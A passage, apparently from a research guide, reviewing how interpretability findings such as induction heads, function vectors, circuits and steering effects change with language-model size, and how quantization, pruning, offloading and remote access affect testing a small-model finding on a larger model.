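1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information about "Zorvan" to the vector at "Petrik", which now records what came before it.
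2. At the second "Zorvan", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose vectors record a preceding "Zorvan", and so to "Petrik".
3. The induction head copies "Petrik" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a surname followed a first name earlier, they help the model predict that surname when the first name reappears, even if the two names never appeared together in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They had causal evidence for small models without feed-forward layers, but mainly correlations for large models. They described their overall case as strong but not conclusive.

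A year later, Todd and colleagues described a different mechanism in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). Some heads produce a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country", called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without demonstrations. The heads with the strongest effect attended mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, and some did not act as induction heads on random repeated tokens.

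In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70M to 7B parameters. They disabled up to 20% of the heads in each model by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. Heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so when Yin and Steinhardt disabled one kind, they left the top 2% of the other active.

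With this control, disabling induction heads in models above 1B parameters reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads reduced it greatly. The gap between the two kinds of heads widened with model size. In the 70M model they mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the 7B one.

Much of the conflict with the 2022 study arises because it defined in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345M parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads also persist in larger models, with similar scores across sizes, which is compatible with the rise in copying of random words described earlier.

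The trend towards function-vector heads is hard to extrapolate to a model with 1 trillion parameters, which would be about 140 times the size of the largest model tested. Eleven of the 12 models came from two old families, GPT-2 and Pythia. The function-vector scores themselves showed no clear trend with size, and they were low in Llama 2 7B, the only model from a third family.

Later work suggests that the balance also depends on how the network is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division of labour in three models, but the two that gained depth during training or reused layers relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. Wang, Tse and Zhu found that, in their small models, function vectors mattered more for recalling stored facts than for understanding a passage. In models that combine attention with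 state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text, the useful function vectors came mainly from the attention layers. Adding function vectors had little effect on Mamba2, which has no attention layers. These differences matter for Kimi K3 because most of its layers use linear attention.

Larger models may also have more ways to do the same job. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with artificial token sequences. Disabling all the identified induction heads reduced the 0.5B and 1.5B models to chance, but a 3B model still did better than chance. The 3B model may have had another mechanism, or the search may have missed some of its induction heads.

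### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, then John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

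To test a circuit, the researchers replaced activations outside it with those from a sentence that has the opposite answer. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The algorithm for the name task was broadly the same in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, and it stayed the same during training even when individual attention heads changed roles. In the 160M model, one name-mover head stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens of training, and other heads took over.

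The models computed the same function with the same kinds of attention head, but their circuits differed. The 160M model's circuit had no heads for detecting duplicate tokens, while the larger models' circuits did. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. The four tasks were simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9B and 12B models out of the circuit search because of the compute required.

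A model that can barely do a task is a poor choice for studying the mechanism behind it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) covers a different task in five Pythia models. The four from 160M to 1.4B were at least 92.9% accurate, but the 70M model was only 30% to 67% accurate, and its circuits differed from the others' on several measures.

Some mechanisms can't be studied in a small model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) examined how DeepMind's 70B Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The 70B model scored 68% when it had to give the letter, while a 7B model from the same family scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7B model scored 32% when the researchers used the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but could not connect it to a letter.

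Using existing methods on the 70B model, Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that together accounted for nearly all of its performance on the task. Explaining what these heads compute was harder. Some seemed to represent "the nth item in a list", but this only partly explained their behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. Researchers can therefore find the relevant parts of a large network without fully understanding what they do.

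### A mechanism traced up to 405B

The best evidence from models above 70B parameters comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. They proposed that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. To answer, it first retrieves the position of the right drink ("the second one"), then uses it to retrieve the drink itself.

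The researchers tested this by copying activations from one story into another. Suppose story A mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In story B, the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers ran the model on story A but replaced its activations at the last token with those from story B. In layers 34 to 52, this changed the answer to beer, which is not the right answer to either story. The copied activations evidently represented "the first drink" rather than "tea". After layer 56, the same replacement changed the answer to tea, so by then the model had retrieved the drink itself.

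Prakash and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B and found the same pattern. This supports the claim that all three models, which span two families and a 29-fold range of sizes, compute the same function by similar steps. But the evidence for the 405B model is coarser. The researchers ran it remotely at 8 bits and lacked the computing power to repeat the tests that locate each piece of information within part of an activation vector. Every experiment used 80 stories whose questions the model already answered correctly. All three models are dense transformers, so a mixture-of-experts model with 1T parameters would differ from them in design as well as in size.

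### Attention design can matter more than size

Many researchers expect circuits to spread over more attention heads as models grow. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested this in Pythia, where each head has its own keys and values, and in Qwen2.5, where groups of heads share them. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to disable, starting with the most important, to remove 80% of a model's performance.

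| Model | Choosing a name | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any steady effect of size within them. A researcher who compared Pythia 1.4B with Qwen2.5 7B would conclude that induction circuits become more concentrated in larger models, even though the count rises with size in both families.

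The cause is less certain because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The paper is also inconsistent about how many heads had to be disabled for facts in the 0.5B Qwen model, with eight in the text and one in the table. In the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first attention layer. Disabling it might disrupt text processing in general rather than a circuit for one task. Venkatesh's controls disabled heads in other layers, so they can't rule this out.

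Other evidence suggests that a model's design affects its circuits. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits differed between architectures at the same size, about 1B parameters, and leaves open whether they also differ at 70B and above.

If circuits correspond across sizes, a small model's circuit should help predict a larger one's. Shao and colleagues scored how much each component mattered in a small model, then learned a matrix that converts these scores into scores for a larger model's components. They judged each prediction by how well the larger model performed when only the highest-scoring components worked normally. For predictions from Llama 3 1B to 3B, on tasks not used to learn the matrix, performance averaged 0.44 on this measure, compared with 0.25 for a random matrix and 0.38 for a direct search of the 3B model.

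The predictions got worse as the gap in size grew, and were much weaker for Qwen2.5. They could beat a direct search, which also suggests that the direct search is a weak benchmark. The method doesn't remove the memory problem either, because learning the matrix requires running the larger model repeatedly with gradients.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on six models from 4B to 72B parameters to judge scenarios under five approaches to ethics, such as deontology and utilitarianism. They then tested each probe on the other four approaches. The probes transferred best about 65% of the way through the network, which is layer 52 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and less well in later layers as the representations became more specialised.

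Xu and colleagues also report that probe accuracy stopped improving by layer 20 in the 4B to 7B models but kept rising until about layer 60 in the 70B model. They suggest that the smaller models run out of capacity. The difference is small as a share of depth, since layer 20 is 71% of the way through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5 7B and layer 60 is 75% of the way through the 70B model. A researcher repeating a probing experiment on a larger model should therefore start at the same relative depth, not the same layer number.

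These turning points may partly result from how the models were tested. In follow-up checks, Xu and colleagues found that the probes relied partly on surface features of the question templates. All six models were given the same templates, so the shared wording, as well as similar representations of ethics, could explain why results were similar across sizes.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to compare across sizes. In the 25M model that Suresh and colleagues trained, putting a typing error in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. The number also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, so the direction of the effect recurs, but the two counts are on different scales because the small model's autoencoder has 4,096 features (eight per dimension of the activation vector) and Llama's has 65,536 (16 per dimension). Matching individual features would be harder still, since even autoencoders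 trained on the same model and data learn different features if their starting weights differ.

Memory is another obstacle. At 16 features per dimension, an autoencoder's size grows with the square of the model's width, the length of its activation vectors. An autoencoder for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096, has about 540M parameters. One for a layer of Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, would have 8.6B, more than all of Llama 3.1 8B.

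### Word frequency as a prior

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a simpler structure in models from 0.4B to 405B. With little context to go on, a model can fall back on how common each token is in general, which is called the unigram prior. In every family they examined, a single direction in the output layer encodes this prior. If λ is the strength of that direction in the model's final vector, the probability of the next token w is proportional to

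(frequency of w)^λ × (support for w from the context).

Suppose one token is 1,000 times as common as another and the context supports both equally. If λ is 0.5, the model gives the common token about 32 times the probability of the rare one. If λ is 0.1, the ratio is about 2. If λ is 0, frequency has no effect.

Liu and colleagues measured λ on 200 Wikipedia passages. It started high and fell as context accumulated, but stayed high when they shuffled the tokens. Late in the passages, its absolute value fell across base models roughly as width^(−2.0 ± 0.2). Llama 3.1 405B is four times as wide as the 8B model, so the fitted law predicts an absolute value one-sixteenth as large.

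In Llama 3.1 70B, λ was negative, which means the model made common tokens less likely than the context alone would. The fitted law uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish a prior that shrinks to zero from one that reverses. If λ became more negative in larger models, its absolute value would rise again.

The law also depends on width, not parameter count. Kimi K2 has 1T parameters but a width of 7,168, less than the 8,192 of Llama 3.1 70B, so the law would predict a slightly stronger prior in Kimi K2. This prediction is untested because Liu and colleagues did not study mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.

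The paper also tests whether the direction affects answers. Multiplying λ by 0.65 in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct removed 14.3% of its errors on school mathematics problems. The same intervention was tried on nine models from 1B to 12B parameters. Each improved at its best setting, but only two improved significantly, and picking the best of several settings is likely to show some improvement by chance. The evidence that the structure exists in large models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that changing it would help them.

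### Whether steering weakens with size

Studies of steering disagree about the effect of size, partly because they measure different things. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, made a steering vector by running the chat models on pairs of examples, one that refuses a harmful request and one that complies. They averaged the differences between the two activation vectors and added the result to one layer at a time. The largest effect they could get shrank from 7B to 70B. Their fitted curve, with x in billions of parameters, is

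effect = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x).

The fitted curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all the decline is between 7B and 13B. The curve has three constants and was fitted to only three sizes, so the fit is no evidence that it holds at other sizes.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that steering reached the same peak effect in Llama 3 8B and 70B, but the 70B model needed stronger steering to get there and its text degraded less at high strengths. Comparing the models at one fixed strength could therefore understate how well steering can work on the larger one. Ali and colleagues suggest trying stronger vectors on large models in future work.

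Among smaller models, steering can become more effective with size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the average effect in Pythia grew about 3.4-fold between 160M and 6.9B, though it levelled off from 2.8B. But *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that OLMo 7B gave better results than OLMo 32B in most of 16 set-ups. The 7B model was significantly better in eight and the 32B model in two. That comparison also scored whether the steered text was coherent and varied, so a large model could respond to steering and still score worse.

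Size explains little of the variation between families. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found a clear effect in all five of its models from 24B to 72B, but the effect was about five times as large in Gemma 2 27B as in Llama 70B. Dense Qwen3 models up to 14B showed no detectable trend with size. Storing a 32B model at 8 bits instead of 16 barely changed the effect, which is useful when a larger model must be quantized to fit in memory.

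Researchers can also reuse a steering vector from a small model in larger ones. In *VERS* (2026), a direction found in Qwen3 1.7B made reasoning models write less and express less doubt. To convert the direction for a larger model, the researchers ran the same text through both models and fitted a linear map between their activations. The converted direction worked at every size tested, up to a 235B mixture-of-experts model.

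A tool that describes the small model's activations in words transferred less well. Rebuilding activations from these descriptions recovered 63% of their variation in the 1.7B model, but only 33% to 39% in the 8B and 30B models. The same direction can therefore steer a model whose activations the original tool only partly captures. All the models came from one family, and fitting the map and tuning the steering strength required running each larger model.

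## Checking a finding on a larger model with the same hardware

A researcher with a finding from an 8B model and one 80 GB GPU can test a larger model by compressing it until it fits, by feeding it through the GPU in pieces, or by using someone else's machines. Compression alters the model, and hosts often compress the models they serve, so a difference between the 8B model and the larger one may come from compression rather than size.

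### How quantization rounds weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the usual formula for the distance between these values. With b bits per weight, it is

s = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1).

The computer stores each weight as a whole number of steps above the smallest weight in its group, and every weight in the group has the same step size, s. If a group of four weights ranges from −0.62 to 0.88, 4 bits give 15 steps of 0.1, and 3 bits give 7 steps of about 0.21.

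| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.62 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 4 bits | −0.62 | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 3 bits | −0.62 | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

One extreme weight can make the other weights in its group less accurate. If the fourth weight were 8.38, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.6, and the second and third weights would both become −0.02. Software therefore uses small groups, often of 128 weights. Smaller groups are more accurate but take more memory, because each one needs its own scale. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), 4-bit weights in groups of 32 take up 5 bits each once the scales are included.

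Three 4-bit methods come up repeatedly in the research. GPTQ corrects for rounding errors layer by layer, AWQ protects the weights that matter most on a sample of text, and NF4 is a number format that needs no sample text.

### Losses by model size and bit width

Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the change in average score, in points, across five mathematics, science and programming tests after AWQ quantization.

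| Model size | Score at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Change at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −1.4 | −16.6 |
| 7B | 63.3 | −1.1 | −6.8 |
| 14B | 71.9 | −1.9 | −5.3 |
| 32B | 74.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

The loss from quantization was small at every model size at 4 bits, but at 3 bits it was five times as large in the 1.5B model as in the 32B one. A study that ran all four models at 3 bits would therefore overstate the benefit of model size. The loss was also greater on harder tests.

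Quantizing the key-value cache can make an ability falsely appear to emerge with scale. QuaRot, a 4-bit method, lowered the 14B model's score by only one point but cut the 7B model's from 63.3 to 6.3. Liu and colleagues traced the collapse to a few extremely large values in the layers that produce the 7B model's keys and values. Another 4-bit method lowered the 7B model's score by only 1.7 points.

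Quantization can change both how a model reasons and how often it is right. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found that 3-bit AWQ cut a 1.5B model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 errors, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of 72 errors at 16 bits. Quantization had the most effect where the model was unsure of the next token, and it made words such as "wait" and "but" more likely. At 4 bits, accuracy and reasoning length stayed close to the original. A 3-bit model of any size is therefore a bad choice for studying hesitation or self-correction.

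Quantizing to 4 bits is riskier with long prompts. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, compared five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average, while the 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8 points (AWQ), 2.7 (GPTQ) and 6.9 (NF4). The losses grew with prompt length. On finding facts in prompts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens in 26 languages, NF4 lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points but raised that of Qwen2.5 72B by 0.6. Some widely used software defaults to NF4 for 4-bit quantization, so a researcher could see a large loss like this without having chosen NF4.

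Few of these studies measured how well a model learns a rule from demonstrations, which is a different skill from finding a fact in a long prompt. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) comes closer, using few-shot tasks to study diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It compared 4-bit and full versions of the models and found no significant change in their tendency to rely on nearby text. The comparison covered only one task, so it supports the use of quantization in that study more than it supports quantization in general.

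### Why equal accuracy can hide changed answers

Quantizing a model makes some of its right answers wrong and some of its wrong answers right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these changes flips and asked why the two kinds nearly cancel out. Each question on a four-option test has three wrong options and only one right one, so one might expect flips to lower accuracy sharply.

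This happens because models tend to give their wrong answers a smaller lead in probability over the second-best option, so a little noise is enough to swap the two. In the 70B Llama 2 chat model, one form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If such a model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, quantization would change 30 right answers and 53 wrong ones. If half of the changed wrong answers became correct, accuracy would drop by only about 0.4 points, although more than 80 answers had changed.

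In published results, compressed models commonly match the original's accuracy but get different items right. Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, covering models from 1.3B to 405B parameters. The typical share of items that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, and in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

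Quantization usually changes fewer answers in larger models. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that in reward models, which score other models' answers, the share of decisions that quantization reversed fell with size, while the changes in accuracy followed no pattern. In Qwen3 8B, the 4-bit format NF4 reversed 1.2% of decisions and changed accuracy by 0.2 points. Very small models can be much less stable. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, an 8-bit copy of a 0.6B model answered 5.0% of questions differently from the original, with almost the same accuracy, and a 4-bit copy differed from the 8-bit copy on 50.6%.

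Answers that flip under quantization matter little to a study that only needs an average score, but they matter more when the researcher wants to know which items a model gets wrong, or when the prompt conflicts with the model's prior. In the Qwen3 experiments with flipped labels, the average margin between the two labels was close to zero in the models up to 4B, and answers with such small margins are the easiest to reverse. Recording the probabilities of both labels, not just the chosen one, shows whether quantization changed the margin substantially or only reversed an answer that was already close.

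### Models released in 4-bit form

Some of the largest open models use 4-bit precision by default. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with simulated rounding from supervised fine-tuning onward, so the model could adapt, and released the weights in the 4-bit format MXFP4. The company had done something similar with Kimi K2 Thinking, because models that write long chains of reasoning tend to get worse when quantized after training, according to InfoQ (2025).

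A researcher who runs Kimi K3 at 4 bits is therefore using the finished model, whereas compressing a 16-bit model to 4 bits degrades it, sometimes considerably. When Liu and colleagues applied MXFP4 to the weights and activations of finished models, the 14B and 32B models lost 14.3 and 12.2 points. Those losses can't be attributed entirely to the lack of adaptive training, because the activations were also cut to 4 bits, while Kimi K3 keeps its activations at 8.

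Native formats complicate comparisons of base and post-trained models. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists the 1.6T base model at 8 bits, whereas the post-trained version stores its experts at 4 bits. If the two respond differently to demonstrations, the difference in precision could be a cause, as could post-training.

### Pruning weakens memory before it weakens use of the prompt

Pruning deletes weights by setting them to zero. The proportion of memory saved is smaller than the proportion of weights deleted, because the computer has to record which weights remain. If 40% of 16-bit weights survive and each original position needs one bit to mark it, the model takes up 7.4 bits per original weight. Quantization to 4 bits saves more, and pruning is now of interest mainly for what researchers learned from it about compression.

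Jin, Clement and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Scaling Down Large Language Models*, found that pruning more than 30% of the weights significantly damaged recall of facts, while pruning 60% to 70% largely preserved the use of information in the prompt. The 2023 version of the paper, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, gives the details for four models from 13B to 33B. The researchers asked how much they could delete before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value:

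- 30% to 40% for questions answered from memory
- 50% to 60% when the prompt contained supporting evidence
- 60% for learning a simple classification rule from demonstrations
- 70% when the prompt contradicted a known fact and the model had to follow the prompt

Pruning can therefore change the result of a study that tests whether a model follows its prior or its prompt. Suppose the demonstrations favour the flipped label with a strength of 4 and a large model's prior favours the original label with a strength of 5. The full model follows its prior. If pruning lowers the prior's strength to 3 and leaves the demonstrations' at 4, the pruned model follows the flipped labels, and the researcher wrongly concludes that large models override their priors.

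This may not apply to label meanings, because Jin and colleagues measured recall of facts, and a pruned model may retain the meaning of "positive" better than it retains who wrote a novel. Quantization may also affect the two abilities differently from pruning. But the result is a good reason to test a compressed model's prior without demonstrations before testing whether demonstrations can override it.

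### Keeping weights outside the GPU

Offloading leaves the model unchanged. The weights stay in ordinary memory or on disk, and the software copies them to the GPU a few layers at a time, which slows each pass through the model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 203 GB at 4 bits, so copying adds about 4 seconds per pass over a connection that carries 50 GB per second, or about 40 seconds from a disk that reads 5 GB per second.

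Whether that is tolerable depends on the length of the answers. A model can process many whole prompts in one pass. If the researcher only needs the probabilities of two labels, 784 prompts in batches of 16 take 49 passes, and copying from ordinary memory adds just over three minutes. Written answers need another pass for every token, so a 20,000-token chain of reasoning would take 22 hours per batch in copying alone.

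A mixture-of-experts model needs less copying per token if the software fetches only the active experts, though a large batch may use nearly all of them. According to Digital Applied, the 1T-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking needs over 512 GB of system memory and at least 32 GB of GPU memory. Disk storage is cheaper than memory but slower, and the main danger for the research is that slow runs tempt people to use fewer items or shorter prompts.

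### Rented GPUs and paid interfaces

A researcher who rents GPUs controls the weights, precision and software, but only if they check the settings. In its *Llama 3.1 405B* guide, the cloud company Vultr runs the model across eight GPUs with both the weights and the key-value cache cut to 8 bits. Eight Nvidia B200s hold about 1,440 GB, enough for the model's 810 GB of weights at 16 bits, so a researcher renting them could skip the compression. The 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 would nearly fill the same eight B200s even at 4 bits.

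Per-token interfaces are simpler, and some are free. NVIDIA's *Models* catalogue offers free access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and to a 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4. In October 2026, the *Inference Service Overview* from Jetstream, an academic cloud, listed four models, including OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b at its native 4 bits. Some hosts don't state the precision, and a host that changes it halfway through an experiment could produce a spurious effect.

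Prices are low enough for a small test. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page lists $4.40 per million output tokens for the open model GLM-5.2 and $50 for the closed Claude Fable 5. If a model writes 5,000 tokens for each of 784 prompts, the output costs about $17 with GLM-5.2 or $196 with Claude Fable 5, plus a charge for reading the prompts.

The interface to a hosted model also limits which experiments are possible. According to its model card, Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, so it can't be compared directly with an 8B base model that replies with a single label. Some interfaces return only text, which rules out measures based on label probabilities. Hosts also withdraw models. LLM Gateway's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* page now lists the model as deactivated. Another group can still repeat the work elsewhere because the weights are open, but no one can check a result from a closed model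 after it is withdrawn.

### Remote access to activations

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers read and change a large model's activations remotely. Researchers write an experiment with its software library, NNsight, test it locally on a small model, and send the same code to run on a large one. Many users share an already loaded model, so nobody has to reserve a whole cluster. *NNsight and NDIF* (2025) notes that NDIF involves less communication than Petals, a system that spreads a model over many people's computers.

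Access is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric* page, only education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the computing resources. Researchers anywhere can run NNsight itself on their own hardware. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and says NDIF can load other models on demand, including checkpoints saved during training. Researchers who have studied a mechanism in an 8B model can therefore look for it in a dense model about fifty times the size.

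### How many items a spot check needs

A spot check repeats the main comparison of a study on one larger model. Suppose the 8B model scored 10 points higher with one kind of demonstration than with another, and both scores were near 50%. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that the test would detect a real 10-point difference four times out of five and would report a non-existent one only one time in twenty. With different items in the two conditions, the number needed in each is

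n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is the accuracy and d is the difference. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, n is 392, or 784 answers in all. Halving d to 0.05 quadruples n.

Using the same items in both conditions usually requires fewer items, because an item that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other. Singh's paired version replaces 2p(1 − p) with q, the share of items answered correctly in exactly one condition. If q is 0.25, the check needs 196 items, each asked twice. If the answers in the two conditions are unrelated, q is 0.5 and pairing saves nothing. The researcher can estimate q from the 8B results before running the larger model.

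These numbers are for testing whether the larger model shows the effect. Testing whether the effect has changed is harder, because all four scores, two per model, contribute error. With separate items for each score, detecting a drop from a 20-point effect at 8B to a 10-point effect at 70B takes about 784 items per score.

A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent. To show that, the researcher has to name the largest difference that would still count as negligible and rule out anything bigger. By Singh's formula, ruling out a difference of 5 points in either direction takes about 620 paired items when q is 0.25, even if the true difference is zero.

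### Telling compression from size

If the larger model fits only at 4 bits, the researcher should first run the 8B model at both 16 and 4 bits. In an invented example, demonstrations raise accuracy by these amounts:

| Model | Precision | Gain from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 bits | 20 points |
| 8B | 4 bits | 15 points |
| 70B | 4 bits | 30 points |

At equal precision, the larger model gains 15 points more than the 8B model. The first and last rows show a difference of only 10 points because they also differ in precision, and compression lowered the 8B model's result by 5 points. The prompts, quantization method and scoring program also have to be the same throughout. A change in scoring alone can outweigh all the other differences. In one of Singh's tests, a different rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

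Some answers change between runs even without quantization. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who counted how many answers changed when they restarted the software or grouped the prompts differently, and attributed only the changes beyond that number to quantization. Running the 16-bit model twice gives this baseline.

The calibration assumes that compression affects both sizes alike, but Mekala and colleagues found a clear exception. NF4 improved the results of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.6% and worsened those of the 70B version by 32%. A researcher who calibrated on the 8B model would have concluded that NF4 was harmless and then attributed the 70B model's failure to its size. Repeating part of the test on the larger model with a second compression method, or at 8 bits on a rented machine, would expose the problem. The calibration prompts should also be as long as those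 in the real test, since the damage from compression grows with prompt length.

Natively 4-bit models can avoid this problem, because a smaller model from the same family may use the same format. The post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, with 284B and 1.6T parameters, both store their experts at 4 bits. Neither fits on one 80 GB card, but comparing them through an interface would keep the number format constant across a nearly sixfold difference in size.

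### What one larger model can refute

One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. If a paper concludes from 8B models that language models can't follow flipped labels, a single 70B model that reliably follows them disproves that conclusion. The 70B model can be quantized, since rounding its weights is unlikely to create a consistent ability to apply a new rule. Pruning is less safe because it might weaken the model's prior and so help it follow the demonstrations.

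A failure is harder to interpret. If the 70B model doesn't show an effect found in the 8B model, the cause could be compression, an unsuitable prompt or a score already near its ceiling. The failure counts against the claim only if the model does well on the same task with ordinary demonstrations, the calibration shows little damage from compression, and the test has enough items to rule out a meaningfully large effect.

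A positive result at 70B shows that the effect is not confined to 8B models, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and they could give matching answers through different mechanisms. A researcher with one GPU could also test a third size from the same family, such as a 3B model that runs uncompressed. This would take almost no extra compute and would at least show whether the change from 8B to 70B continues one already present between 3B and 8B.
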